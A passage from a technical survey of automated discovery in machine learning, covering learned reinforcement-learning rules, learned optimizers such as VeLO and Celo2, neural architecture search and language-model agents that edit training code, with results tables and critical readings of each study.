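Gaspard used DiscoRL's procedure to train a rule on 16 of these games, then froze it and trained new agents with it. The trained rule beat the untrained one on all 26 games in the study, six of them designed by people. DQN beat the trained rule on 25 of the 26. The table gives average scores on the six human-designed games after four million steps. Higher is better.

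| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The comparison doesn't show that random games are worse training material than human-made ones. GREMLIN trained for about 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion, roughly 150 times as many, to reach its best rule. Disco103 also did worse than DQN on four of the six games, although it had trained at full scale. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, so a rule that suits large agents may not suit them.

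People also helped choose the games. Gaspard set the range of speeds and noise levels, the length of an episode and the two-part reward. A candidate game entered the pool only if a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies on it. This was a sensible way to discard hopeless games, but it also meant that a rule could not train on games it was capable of learning if this hand-designed algorithm failed on them.

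### Learning beside a partner

DiscoRL's training games each had a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, put Disco103 into teams in which the partner was learning too, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. To see which agent was responsible for an improvement, they paired the versions of each agent from before and after training with both versions of its partner.

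On a short navigation task, Disco103's team improved its score by 1.066. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.119 lower than before training. Changes in the partner and the two agents' adaptation to each other therefore contributed about 1.185. A search that selected learning rules by team score would have treated this as a success, although the agent itself had become slightly worse.

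Disco103 performed well in other settings. With eight times as much navigation training, it overtook MAPPO. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup, MAPPO scored 18.49 with its usual partner but 2.99 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 9.96 for Disco103. MAPPO's teams had settled into fixed habits, and its agents often collided with or blocked new partners.

Luo and Li also trained the learning rule further with partners. Rules transferred better when the partner learned from separate experience (a score change of +0.21) than when it learned from their shared games (−0.36). Someone therefore has to choose the kind of partner, which determines whether the extra training helps or hurts.

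### Language models that propose the rules

The rule a meta-network learns is hard to interpret. A language model can instead write candidate rules as code, test them and suggest improvements. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares this approach with training a neural rule directly and with converting a trained rule into a formula or another network.

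In one test, the rule replaced the part of PPO, a popular algorithm, that discourages sudden changes in behaviour. The language model's rules did worse than the neural ones on the games used in the search but best on new games, probably because they stayed close to PPO. The language model needed a good hand-made algorithm to start from. Goldie and colleagues had no suitable one for the 2020 system with its meaningless predictions, so they left the language model out of that test. It also did badly when a rule had many inputs, and they concluded that neural rules scale best. They ran each search only once, so some of the rankings could be due to luck.

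*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to rewrite five parts of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. The parts cover how an algorithm processes observations, estimates value, computes its losses and explores. The system first changes one part at a time, favouring parts where changes have helped, and later allows changes to several at once. It runs every candidate for 50,000 steps, the most promising for longer, and five finalists for a million.

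The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40 per cent for SAC, 84 per cent for PPO and 32 per cent for DQN. But when Li and colleagues started from stronger open-source versions of SAC, the median gain was 2.6 per cent. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, their own SAC improved from 5,094 to 9,054, still below the 11,002 that the open-source version scored before any evolution.

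Even the small gains may be overstated. The reported scores seem to come from the same three runs that Li and colleagues used to pick a winner from the five finalists, which would favour lucky programs. Scores also varied widely between runs, and on one robot task the same program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9.

The most common discovery was to stop squaring large prediction errors in the loss, which 16 of the 17 best SAC programs and all five for PPO did. A typical replacement was the Huber loss, which is δ²/2 when |δ| ≤ 1 and |δ| − ½ otherwise, where δ is the error. An error of 10 then adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50, so a few large errors can't dominate training. The Huber loss is decades old, and Gaspard's ordinary DQN baseline already used it.

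### Whether the objective has gone or moved

In all of these systems, people still choose an objective, but at a different level. DiscoRL removed the formula for what an agent should predict, but its designers still judged the learned rule by reward in games they had picked. The choice of games affected the rule's quality, as the improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 shows. The partners in Luo and Li's work had a similar effect. RLDiscover's short first trial is also part of its objective, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it discards programs that start slowly but finish well.

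Moving a human choice can be worthwhile even if it doesn't remove the choice. Defining a win in a game takes much less insight than working out what an agent should predict along the way, and DiscoRL's rule worked on games it wasn't trained on. The Huber-style losses come closer to removing the choice, since they appeared on nearly every task and from both weak and strong starting programs. However, the language model that proposed them was presumably trained on text describing them, so some of the human choice may have entered that way.

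None of this yet helps much with next-token prediction. Learning a better loss for a language model would require an outer score, and the obvious one is next-token accuracy on new text, which Cao and Yang, and also Kumar and colleagues, consider inadequate. A score for concepts that prove useful only years later would run into the verifier gap, and learning that score would require yet another score.

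Picbreeder came closest to working without a written objective because it relied on people at every step. If a picture of an egg began to look like a teapot, a visitor could decide to start pursuing the teapot.

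## Learned optimizers compared with hand-designed ones

An objective ranks settings of the weights, and the optimizer determines how training moves between them. Most hand-designed optimizers are formulas of a few lines. Researchers have tried replacing them with small neural networks or with formulas found by automated search, and some of these now perform about as well as the best hand-designed ones. Whether this matters for concepts depends on whether an optimizer affects what a network learns or only how fast it learns.

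### Gradient descent and Adam

Gradient descent, w ← w − ηg, uses the same learning rate η for every weight. If one weight has a gradient of 10 and another has a gradient of 0.01, the first moves a thousand times as far. Adam evens this out with its two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, with a tiny ε to prevent division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ).

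On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η, whether its gradient is 10 or 0.01. If a weight's gradient later keeps flipping between +1 and −1, m shrinks to about 0.05 while v stays near 1, and the weight hardly moves. AdamW, the version most developers use, adds weight decay.

### Muon and Lion

Adam treats each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a layer's whole table of weights. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the running average of the gradient, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, and sets every strength to 1:

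W ← W − η UVᵀ

Suppose the first gradient is a table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It combines a pattern in which all four entries have the same sign, with strength 4, and a pattern in which the diagonal and off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, with strength 2.

| Rule | Rows of the first update | Strength of first pattern | Strength of second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
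| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's update drops the weaker pattern, while Muon's gives both patterns the same strength. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, a step called orthogonalization.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which Muon trained nearly twice as fast as Adam. They also list several production-scale language models whose developers use Muon, including DeepSeek-V4. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) cite DeepSeek-V4 as a sign that Muon is becoming a new default.

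Lion came from a search. In 2023, researchers at Google had a program evolve short optimizer programs, much as Co-Reyes and colleagues had evolved loss functions. Lion keeps one running average where Adam keeps two:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η (sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Apart from the weight decay λw, Lion moves every weight up or down by exactly η. Adam does the same when its averaging is switched off, so the search that found Lion ended up close to an existing rule. The main 2026 tests of learned optimizers use AdamW and Muon as hand-designed baselines and leave Lion out.

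### An optimizer that is itself a network

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small network f, whose own weights φ come from meta-training:

w ← w − η f_φ(g, w, m, v, …)

The inputs to the network f are the weight, its gradient and running averages like Adam's. If f returned m̂/(√v̂ + ε), the rule would be Adam. The same small network is applied to every weight, so its size does not depend on the size of the model. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a common design with 39 inputs per weight, two layers of four units and 197 parameters.

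Meta-training repeats three steps:

1. Choose a small task, such as classifying tiny images, and give a network random weights.
2. Train that network with f_φ for T steps and record the loss along the way. Researchers call this unrolling.
3. Change φ so that the average loss over such a run would be lower.

The last step is awkward because φ affects the loss through every one of the T updates, and gradients traced back through all of them become very noisy. Researchers usually add random noise εᵢ to φ instead, rerun the training and see what happens to the recorded loss J:

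slope of J ≈ (1/nσ²) Σ J(φ + εᵢ) εᵢ

Here n is the number of trials and σ is the typical size of the noise. If raising one parameter in φ by 0.01 gives a loss of 2.1 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.9, the estimated slope is 10, so meta-training lowers that parameter. A variant that takes less compute updates φ about every 50 steps without restarting the run.

### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months to train a learned optimizer (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Moudgil and colleagues put this at about ten times the computing used for GPT-3. The training tasks included image models, language models and other learned optimizers. For each table of weights, a recurrent network generated the parameters of a tiny network that updated the individual weights, so the update rule could change during a run.

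VeLO, a learned optimizer, had no learning rate to tune. It trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks tested, and on about half of them Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. But as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, the user had to supply the total number of training steps in advance. VeLO often cut the loss sharply just before the end, so stopping a run early would have lost much of the benefit.

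Metz and colleagues also reported that their learned optimizer fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even with four times as much data per step. Its relative performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps. It worked poorly when a finished run was extended, and in one test a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

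### Why rules from short runs fail on long ones

VeLO's meta-training included few models with 25 million weights or more, and most of its runs had at most 20,000 steps. Longer runs take more compute, but each run still tests only one version of φ, the learned optimizer's parameters.

A serious fault in an update rule may not show up in a short run. If a rule makes a network's weights 0.1 per cent larger at every step, they are 17 per cent larger after 160 steps, which may do no harm, but about 10⁴³ times as large after 100,000. VeLO had a similar problem on a language model with 100 million weights. The signals inside the network kept growing, and many runs broke down until Metz and colleagues added weight decay.

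*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien et al., 2026) gives a second reason. Every meta-training run includes the early steps, but only long runs reach the later ones, where small errors have had time to build up. Meta-training therefore keeps returning to the early steps, which the learned rule already handles well. Celo2's meta-training, for example, sampled run lengths log-uniformly between 100 and 2,000 steps, so about half the runs ended before step 450.

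### Celo2

In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo2, which needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. It learned from four collections of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Three changes made the cheap training work:

- People still set the learning rate, and the network learns only the rest of the rule.
- Celo2 divides each update by its own typical size, so the learned network determines the direction of a step but not its length.
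- Meta-training multiplies the starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which forces the rule to cope with very different scales.

Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on. Moudgil and colleagues say in one place that it outperformed tuned AdamW and VeLO on this model, and in another that it was competitive with them. To save computing, they trained this model on half as much text per weight as their smaller ones.

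The full version of Celo2 is only partly learned. It orthogonalizes the learned network's output as Muon does, and it uses AdamW for the embeddings (the weights that represent tokens) and one-dimensional groups of weights. Celo2-base omits both additions and uses the learned rule everywhere. It was also stable when training a language model with 124 million weights, but each hand-designed addition improved the results, and the improvement was larger when the additions were also used during meta-training.

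The learned part of Celo2 added little in a comparison with Muon on the same 124-million-weight model. With matching step sizes, the only difference was that Muon orthogonalized a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalized the learned network's output. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Without the matching step size, Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon at 3.3679.

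Moudgil and colleagues' own design choices made a much larger difference. They tested several on a language model with 30 million weights.

| Version of Celo2-base | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Without random rescaling of starting weights | 4.417 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| Without dividing the update by its size | 3.961 |
| Longer memory for squared gradients (0.999 instead of 0.95) | 3.893 |

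By the removal test, Celo2 has therefore moved much of the choice of optimizer into its meta-training setup. The table also weakens the claim that a rule whose weights were learned from tiny images transfers to language without help, because Moudgil and colleagues used language results to decide how to build and train the rule.

### Recombining old gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, used a different design. Their optimizer, from October 2026, stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first slot holds the latest gradient, the next an average of up to two earlier ones, then up to four, eight and so on. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network of about 37,000 weights chooses how much of each average to use:

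update = −(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_H S_H)

S₁ to S_H are the stored averages, and the α values are never negative. Six slots cover 63 steps. Each extra slot doubles the period, so 17 slots cover 131,071 steps.

Meta-training took under one GPU-hour and used four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each, in runs of 160 steps. Choi and colleagues then tested the optimizer on two small language models, BERT-Tiny for 100,000 steps and GPT-Tiny for 50,000. Training remained stable in both runs. In the main results, Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer, while the learned rule updated everything else. The table gives the final loss on new text.

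| Model | Learned rule with Adam's help | Learned rule for all weights | Adam for all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 3.463 | 3.889 | 3.810 to 3.815 |
| GPT-Tiny | 4.250 | 4.299 | 4.268 |

In the headline setup, Adam updated most of the weights. GPT-Tiny has about 6.4 million weights (50,000 × 128) in its vocabulary, which Adam updated, and about 0.4 million in its two layers. Replacing Adam with the learned rule everywhere made both models worse, and a training step on GPT-Tiny took 2.3 times as long. The comparison used Adam's default settings.

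Still, the result shows that a rule learned on very short runs can remain stable on very long ones. It probably helps that each update is a mixture of real past gradients and that a separate limit keeps the mixture from growing too large. The long memory also matters for quality. With only six memory slots, BERT-Tiny's loss rose from 3.463 to 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's.

### Imitating a hand-designed optimizer first

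Huang and colleagues tried to fix the meta-training. Their method, ELO, saves a practice run at the point where its loss was lowest. Most later runs start from a saved point instead of random weights. This shifts practice towards the later steps where learned rules usually fail.

On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a half-trained rule could not handle the harder starting points. Huang and colleagues therefore had the rule begin by imitating a hand-designed optimizer. At first the hand-designed optimizer makes the updates, and the learned rule is scored on how closely it matches them. The learned rule gradually takes over the updates, and its score shifts to the task loss.

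ELO took less than seven GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues tested it with two kinds of image model on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and report the percentage of new photographs each model classified correctly.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Small per-weight network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| The same network with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
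| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest that meta-training on larger tasks would help, but they didn't have enough compute to try it.

Celo2 did best after copying Muon, while the small per-weight network did best after copying Adam. The earlier table of gradients shows why the small network could not have copied Muon exactly. If the table's rows change from (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (3, 1) and (−1, 3), the top-right entry is still 1, and the average squared gradients in its row and column stay the same. A rule that receives only those quantities must give the entry the same update as before, but Muon's update for it changes from 0 to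 about 0.32. More meta-training would not remove this limit on what the optimizer can express. Moudgil and colleagues got around it by adding orthogonalization by hand.

### Whether the optimizer changes what a network learns

Two optimizers can fit the same data perfectly and still end with different weights. Suppose a model predicts ax + by, both weights start at zero, and the only training example has x = 2, y = 1 and a target of 5. The gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, so gradient descent ends at a = 2, b = 1. Adam changes both weights by equal amounts at each step and ends with both at 5/3. For a new input with x = 0 and y = 1, the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the model trained with Adam predicts about 1.67.

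Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer, along with the architecture, helps determine which functions a network can reach. In one experiment, they trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. Starting from the same weights, networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes in one weight affect the gradients of others, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with gradient descent or AdamW.

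Designers can use an optimizer to obtain a particular kind of solution. If each weight's step is proportional to the weight's own size, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights then tend to stay near zero, so developers can delete many after training with little loss of accuracy. Training this way is slower and needs more careful tuning.

Ruan and colleagues compared what larger networks learned by training two image models with gradient descent, Adam and Muon, and two language models with Adam and Muon. Each optimizer got the same data and amount of training. The Muon versions generally did better on blurred or noisy images and on text with typing errors, and they did as well or better when adapted to new tasks. Part of this advantage may come from speed, since a faster optimizer gets further in the same amount of training. Ruan and colleagues do prove that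 Muon separates classes more clearly than Adam at the same loss, but only for a one-layer model with idealized training.

Dragutinović and colleagues avoided this problem with tasks on which both optimizers fitted the training data. In one, a small Transformer learned to count around a ring of eight numbers in different steps. A step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training data included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 but not −2. The network handled −2 nearly as well as 2 when trained with gradient descent but badly when trained with Muon, which suggests that it learned the steps more separately with Muon.

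The proposed explanation is that gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, so it finds a simple shared rule before it memorizes exceptions. In a simplified mathematical model, the time to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to 1/s under gradient descent and to √s under a simplified Muon. If two patterns have strengths 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weaker one, while the simplified Muon learns both at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker one first.

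Gradient descent isn't better than Muon in general. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image networks on handwritten digits in which one extra pixel gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with gradient descent relied on it less than those trained with Muon and did better on images without it. When the pixel was bright, the networks trained with Muon did better. The tests were tiny, and plain gradient descent trains large language models poorly, so developers can't just switch to it.

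Researchers also disagree about whether a high effective rank is good. Effective rank is 1 if a network's internal activity varies in a single direction and 10 if it varies equally in ten. Ruan and colleagues found that a language model trained with Muon averaged 16.0 across its layers, compared with 11.1 for one trained with Adam, and took the higher rank as a sign of richer features. In another test by Dragutinović and colleagues, the high effective rank of a network trained with the simplified Muon was a sign of memorizing, because the task needed only four directions. Pascanu and colleagues also linked low effective rank to less forgetting. Effective rank alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a useful concept.

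In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), identical networks trained on Kumar and colleagues' skull picture reached different final losses under Adam and Muon. The optimizer also strongly affected how fractured the networks' representations were, and networks that fitted the picture better tended to have better organized representations. Some of the disorder that Kumar and colleagues found may therefore come from their choice of optimizer, as well as from training towards a fixed target.

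Learned optimizers seem to have biases that nobody designed. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that their learned optimizers overfitted with the amount of image distortion that suited AdamW. The learned optimizers did best with more distortion, while AdamW got worse. This difference came from meta-training, which in Celo2's case rewards a low average training loss. That objective does not favor finding the shared rule in the counting task, because finding it helps only on a step size that was missing from the training data.

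## Architecture search and AI agents that rewrite training code

The search that produced Lion could edit only short optimizer programs. Researchers have also automated the search for architectures, first with systems that chose from a list of parts and later with AI agents that can rewrite any line of the training code. A larger search space allows more novel designs, but good designs are usually rarer in it, so the search needs more computing or better guidance.

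### Searching a list of parts

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others. The first network specified an image classifier one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. They trained each classifier and used its accuracy as a reward, which made the first network more likely to repeat successful choices. They tried 12,800 designs, training up to 800 at once on 800 GPUs. The best was about as accurate as the best hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

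Later systems needed less computation because they designed only a small block of layers, called a cell, while people decided how to stack the copies. One such system evolved its cells with regularized evolution, the method Co-Reyes and colleagues later used on loss functions.

DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2018, replaced the population with a single large network. On each connection, the network runs every allowed operation oᵢ and blends the results:

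output = Σ pᵢ oᵢ(x), where pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

A softmax converts the α values of the candidate operations into shares, so two operations with α values of 1 and 0 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Gradient descent adjusts the α values along with the ordinary weights, and at the end the researchers keep the operations with the largest shares. This method reduced the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few.

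A DARTS cell has four internal nodes. Each node takes two inputs from earlier nodes and applies an operation from a fixed set of seven to each input. This allows about a billion cells (1 × 3 × 6 × 10 ways to connect the nodes, times 7⁸ choices of operation).

The seven operations were convolutions, pooling steps and similar parts that had worked well in hand-designed networks, so most combinations made a decent classifier. The best DARTS cells misclassified 2.76 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, and cells drawn at random from the same space misclassified 3.29 per cent. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar let randomly chosen candidates share weights, as DARTS does, and reached an error rate of 2.85 per cent. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the design of the search space. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites several studies in which the expressiveness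 of the search space mattered at least as much as the search algorithm.

### AutoML-Zero

In AutoML-Zero (2020), Esteban Real, who had led the work on regularized evolution, and three colleagues at Google searched for whole learning algorithms, trying to do without ready-made parts. They represented each algorithm as a short program with three functions, built from basic mathematical operations. Setup runs once, Predict runs on every example, and Learn runs after each training example, when the program can see the correct answer.

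A program in this style that learns a linear rule could look like this, where s marks a single number and v a list of numbers:

```
Setup:    s2 = 0.1            (learning rate)
Predict:  s1 = dot(v0, v1)    (v0 = input, v1 = weights)
Learn:    s3 = s0 - s1        (s0 = correct answer)
          s3 = s3 * s2
          v2 = s3 * v0
          v1 = v1 + v2
```

Suppose the weights start at zero, the input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 5. The first prediction is 0, so the error is 5. The program scales this to 0.5 and adds (0.5, 1) to the weights. Its next prediction for the same input is 2.5. The program is carrying out gradient descent, although none of its lines refers to gradients.

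Evolution started with all three functions empty. A mutation could insert a random line, delete a line, replace every line in one function, or change one of a line's inputs. The search used the same method as regularized evolution to choose which programs to copy and which to discard.

On tasks that no linear rule could solve, the search produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of tracing an error back through the layers. Such a program has to predict

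h = max(0, Wx), y = u · h

and then use the error e, the correct answer minus y, to update both sets of weights:

u ← u + ηe h

W ← W + ηe (u ∘ step(Wx)) xᵀ

Here ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and step returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest. This takes about a dozen lines with one operation per line.

Real and colleagues then ran the search on small image tasks, in which a program had to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. Their best program scored about 84 per cent on new images, compared with 82 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 78 per cent for a linear model. The search also found that it could add noise to the inputs, rescale gradients and average the weights over time. These techniques were already known, but the search had no access to text describing them.

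### What AutoML-Zero was given

Real and colleagues left out derivatives and ready-made machine-learning parts, but they still supplied a great deal:

- the split into Setup, Predict and Learn, and the order in which the functions run;
- a memory made of single numbers, lists and tables of fixed sizes;
- about 65 operations, including matrix multiplication, the maximum of two quantities and the step function;
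- the training tasks and the accuracy score;
- the kinds of mutation, the selection rule and limits on program length.

The list of operations matters most here because it includes one for every symbol in the formulas for backpropagation. For example, it includes the step function, which is the slope of max(0, x). A search without the step function would have had to build it from other operations first.

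Even with this help, good programs were extremely rare. Real and colleagues estimated that as few as one candidate in 10¹² may work for a task as simple as fitting a linear rule. By Lenat's count, about two thirds of AM's new concepts were at least defensible. The two figures measure different things, since Lenat counted edits to concepts that already worked and Real and colleagues counted random programs. But the difference is so large that AutoML-Zero's notation probably fits learning algorithms much less closely than LISP fitted elementary mathematics.

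AutoML-Zero made up for this by testing up to about 10,000 tiny programs a second on each processor core. At that rate, 10¹² candidates take about three years on one core, or a little over a day on a thousand. It also used evolution, which beat random search by a margin that grew as the tasks became harder, whereas random search had nearly matched DARTS. A smaller margin tends to suggest that people have built more into the search space, because random search does well only where good designs are common.

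### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Testing a change to a language model takes minutes or days, so a search that succeeds once in 10¹² tries is impractical. Language models can raise the success rate because they have learned from large amounts of published code and research which changes people usually make, and can propose edits that a programmer might try. Their search space is also very wide, since it includes any code they can write.

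The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a minimal version of this idea, called autoresearch. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe its loop:

1. A language-model agent edits the script that trains a small language model.
2. The script runs for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The agent reads the loss on text held back from training, in bits per byte.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old script.

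An agent can run 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. Jain and colleagues model this loop of editing code and running experiments as a reinforcement learning decision process. The state is the current code plus the results of earlier experiments, an action is an edit, and the reward is how far the new loss falls below the best so far. They propose training the agent on these rewards so that it learns which kinds of edits tend to help.

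Their analysis includes a formula that shows why the hit rate matters. If each edit has a probability p of being an improvement, the number of experiments needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one improvement is

T = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If one edit in a hundred helps, T is about 300, or 25 hours of five-minute runs. If one in 10¹² helps, the runs would take about 28 million years. The formula assumes that p stays the same, which is unlikely once the agent has found the easy improvements.

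Jain and colleagues report that their trained agent cut the loss from 2.847 to 2.681 overnight, but the results are hard to trust. They say they adjusted the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic has not released those weights. Their formula for the speedup from stopping bad runs early gives about 1.5 with their own inputs, but they report 1.35. In any case, the changes they describe were modest. The agent raised one learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0028, cut a weight-decay setting from 0.1 to 0.04, loosened the limit on large gradients during the first tenth of training, added two layers, and rescaled some vectors inside attention, a step already common in language models.

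The loop also keeps some hand-chosen parts fixed, including the tokenizer (with a vocabulary of 4,096), the data and the score. Jain and colleagues accept that a more powerful agent would change the tokenizer and the data too. The five-minute limit compares designs only on how well they learn in five minutes, although they argue that it makes all designs directly comparable. A design that learns slowly at first but ends with a lower loss would lose every comparison, just as learned optimizers trained on short runs often failed on long ones.

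### A language model that writes the search space

AgentNAS (Jeong and colleagues, July 2026) combines a language model with an ordinary search. The model first proposes complete networks for a task, up to 160 times, using the training results to revise its proposals. It then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. Regularized evolution then searches for the best combination of modules, with another 160 trials.

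Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, from classifying photographs to predicting the flow of fluid through a porous material. It beat the published results on 11 of them, including results from several networks that experts had designed for the task. The seed alone beat the published results on 10. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the seed had an error of 45.1 per cent and the search cut it to 38.7, compared with 48.2 for the best earlier method. For seven of the tasks, they hid the subject and gave the model only the shapes of the data, the loss and a placeholder name. The model could inspect the data, but it identified the subject only once, when it recognised chess positions.

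The search added less than the headline result suggests. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten random seeds each, the search improved test scores significantly on only three. Random search did as well as evolution, and each did better on three of the six tasks. The search space again mattered more than the search algorithm, but this time a language model had written the space. The table compares percentage error after random search in this space and in einspace, a far more expressive space that builds networks from basic operations according to a grammar.

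| Task | Space written by the model, 160 designs | einspace, 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | 0.46 | 12.99 |
| Classifying tiled photographs | 11.28 | 69.10 |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 33.51 | 38.54 |

Some of the difference comes from training settings, which AgentNAS also tuned. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's settings, the networks still beat einspace on four of six tasks.

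AgentNAS gets its high hit rate by ruling out most possible networks. In an early version, the model made a slot for every operation, which gave up to 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to search. Jeong and colleagues then had it group operations into blocks, noting that smaller pieces allow the network's layout to change but make the search unstable. Like AM's definitions, a large network built from tiny pieces rarely works after a random edit.

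The search recombined available components. For the chess task, three language models had proposed three different seeds, and the search added gates or small convolutions where a seed lacked them. For the tiled photographs, it kept adding forms of channel attention, a published technique that gives more weight to some of a network's feature maps than to others. The search could help only if the slots contained useful options. On the fluid-flow task, every alternative that one model wrote for a key layer kept the seed's way of mixing channels, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Another model happened to include a layer that worked differently, and the search picked it.

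### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave a single agent much more freedom. As in Karpathy's loop, the agent proposed a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment, interpreted the result, and kept or reverted the change. It ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. Its task was to improve an unusual image network in which attention compares feature channels rather than parts of the image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem because published recipes mostly do not fit it, so the language model's usual choices were likely to be partly wrong.

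On CIFAR-10, the agent raised accuracy from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent, a gain of 26.92 points.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding a feed-forward layer to each attention block | 21.41 |
| Tuning the training settings | 2.58 |
| Other published parts and layouts | 2.46 |
| Other small changes | 0.47 |

The first change, adding feed-forward layers, accounted for about 80 per cent of the gain. Almost every Transformer has these layers, so their absence was an obvious omission. Safdar and Saadeldin write that the agent "selected" its ideas from published work and adapted them, rather than inventing them. By their account, the whole improvement came from tuning and recombination.

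In their log, the agent's hit rate fell after the first 13 ideas. Four of the first six ideas worked, then five of the next seven, then six of the next 29. The average gain per success across these three groups fell from 5.71 points to 0.32 and then 0.17. AM's hit rate fell because its definitions grew longer, whereas this agent seems to have run out of useful changes to settings, since only two of its first 42 ideas involved more than that.

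The researchers then gave the agent access to research papers and told it that it could change the code. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and accuracy began to improve again. Because the researchers also rewrote the instructions at that point, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the papers.

Many of the agent's limits came from the rules it worked under. It had one current best design and had to keep or revert each change, so it could not return to an earlier design or combine two changes that had each failed alone. But it was sometimes cautious even when the rules allowed bolder ideas. In the last phase, on the larger ImageNet photographs, it improved accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent with a published shortcut for attention. It then tried five small variations on that shortcut, and all failed. During this stretch, its notes included an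 instruction to move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

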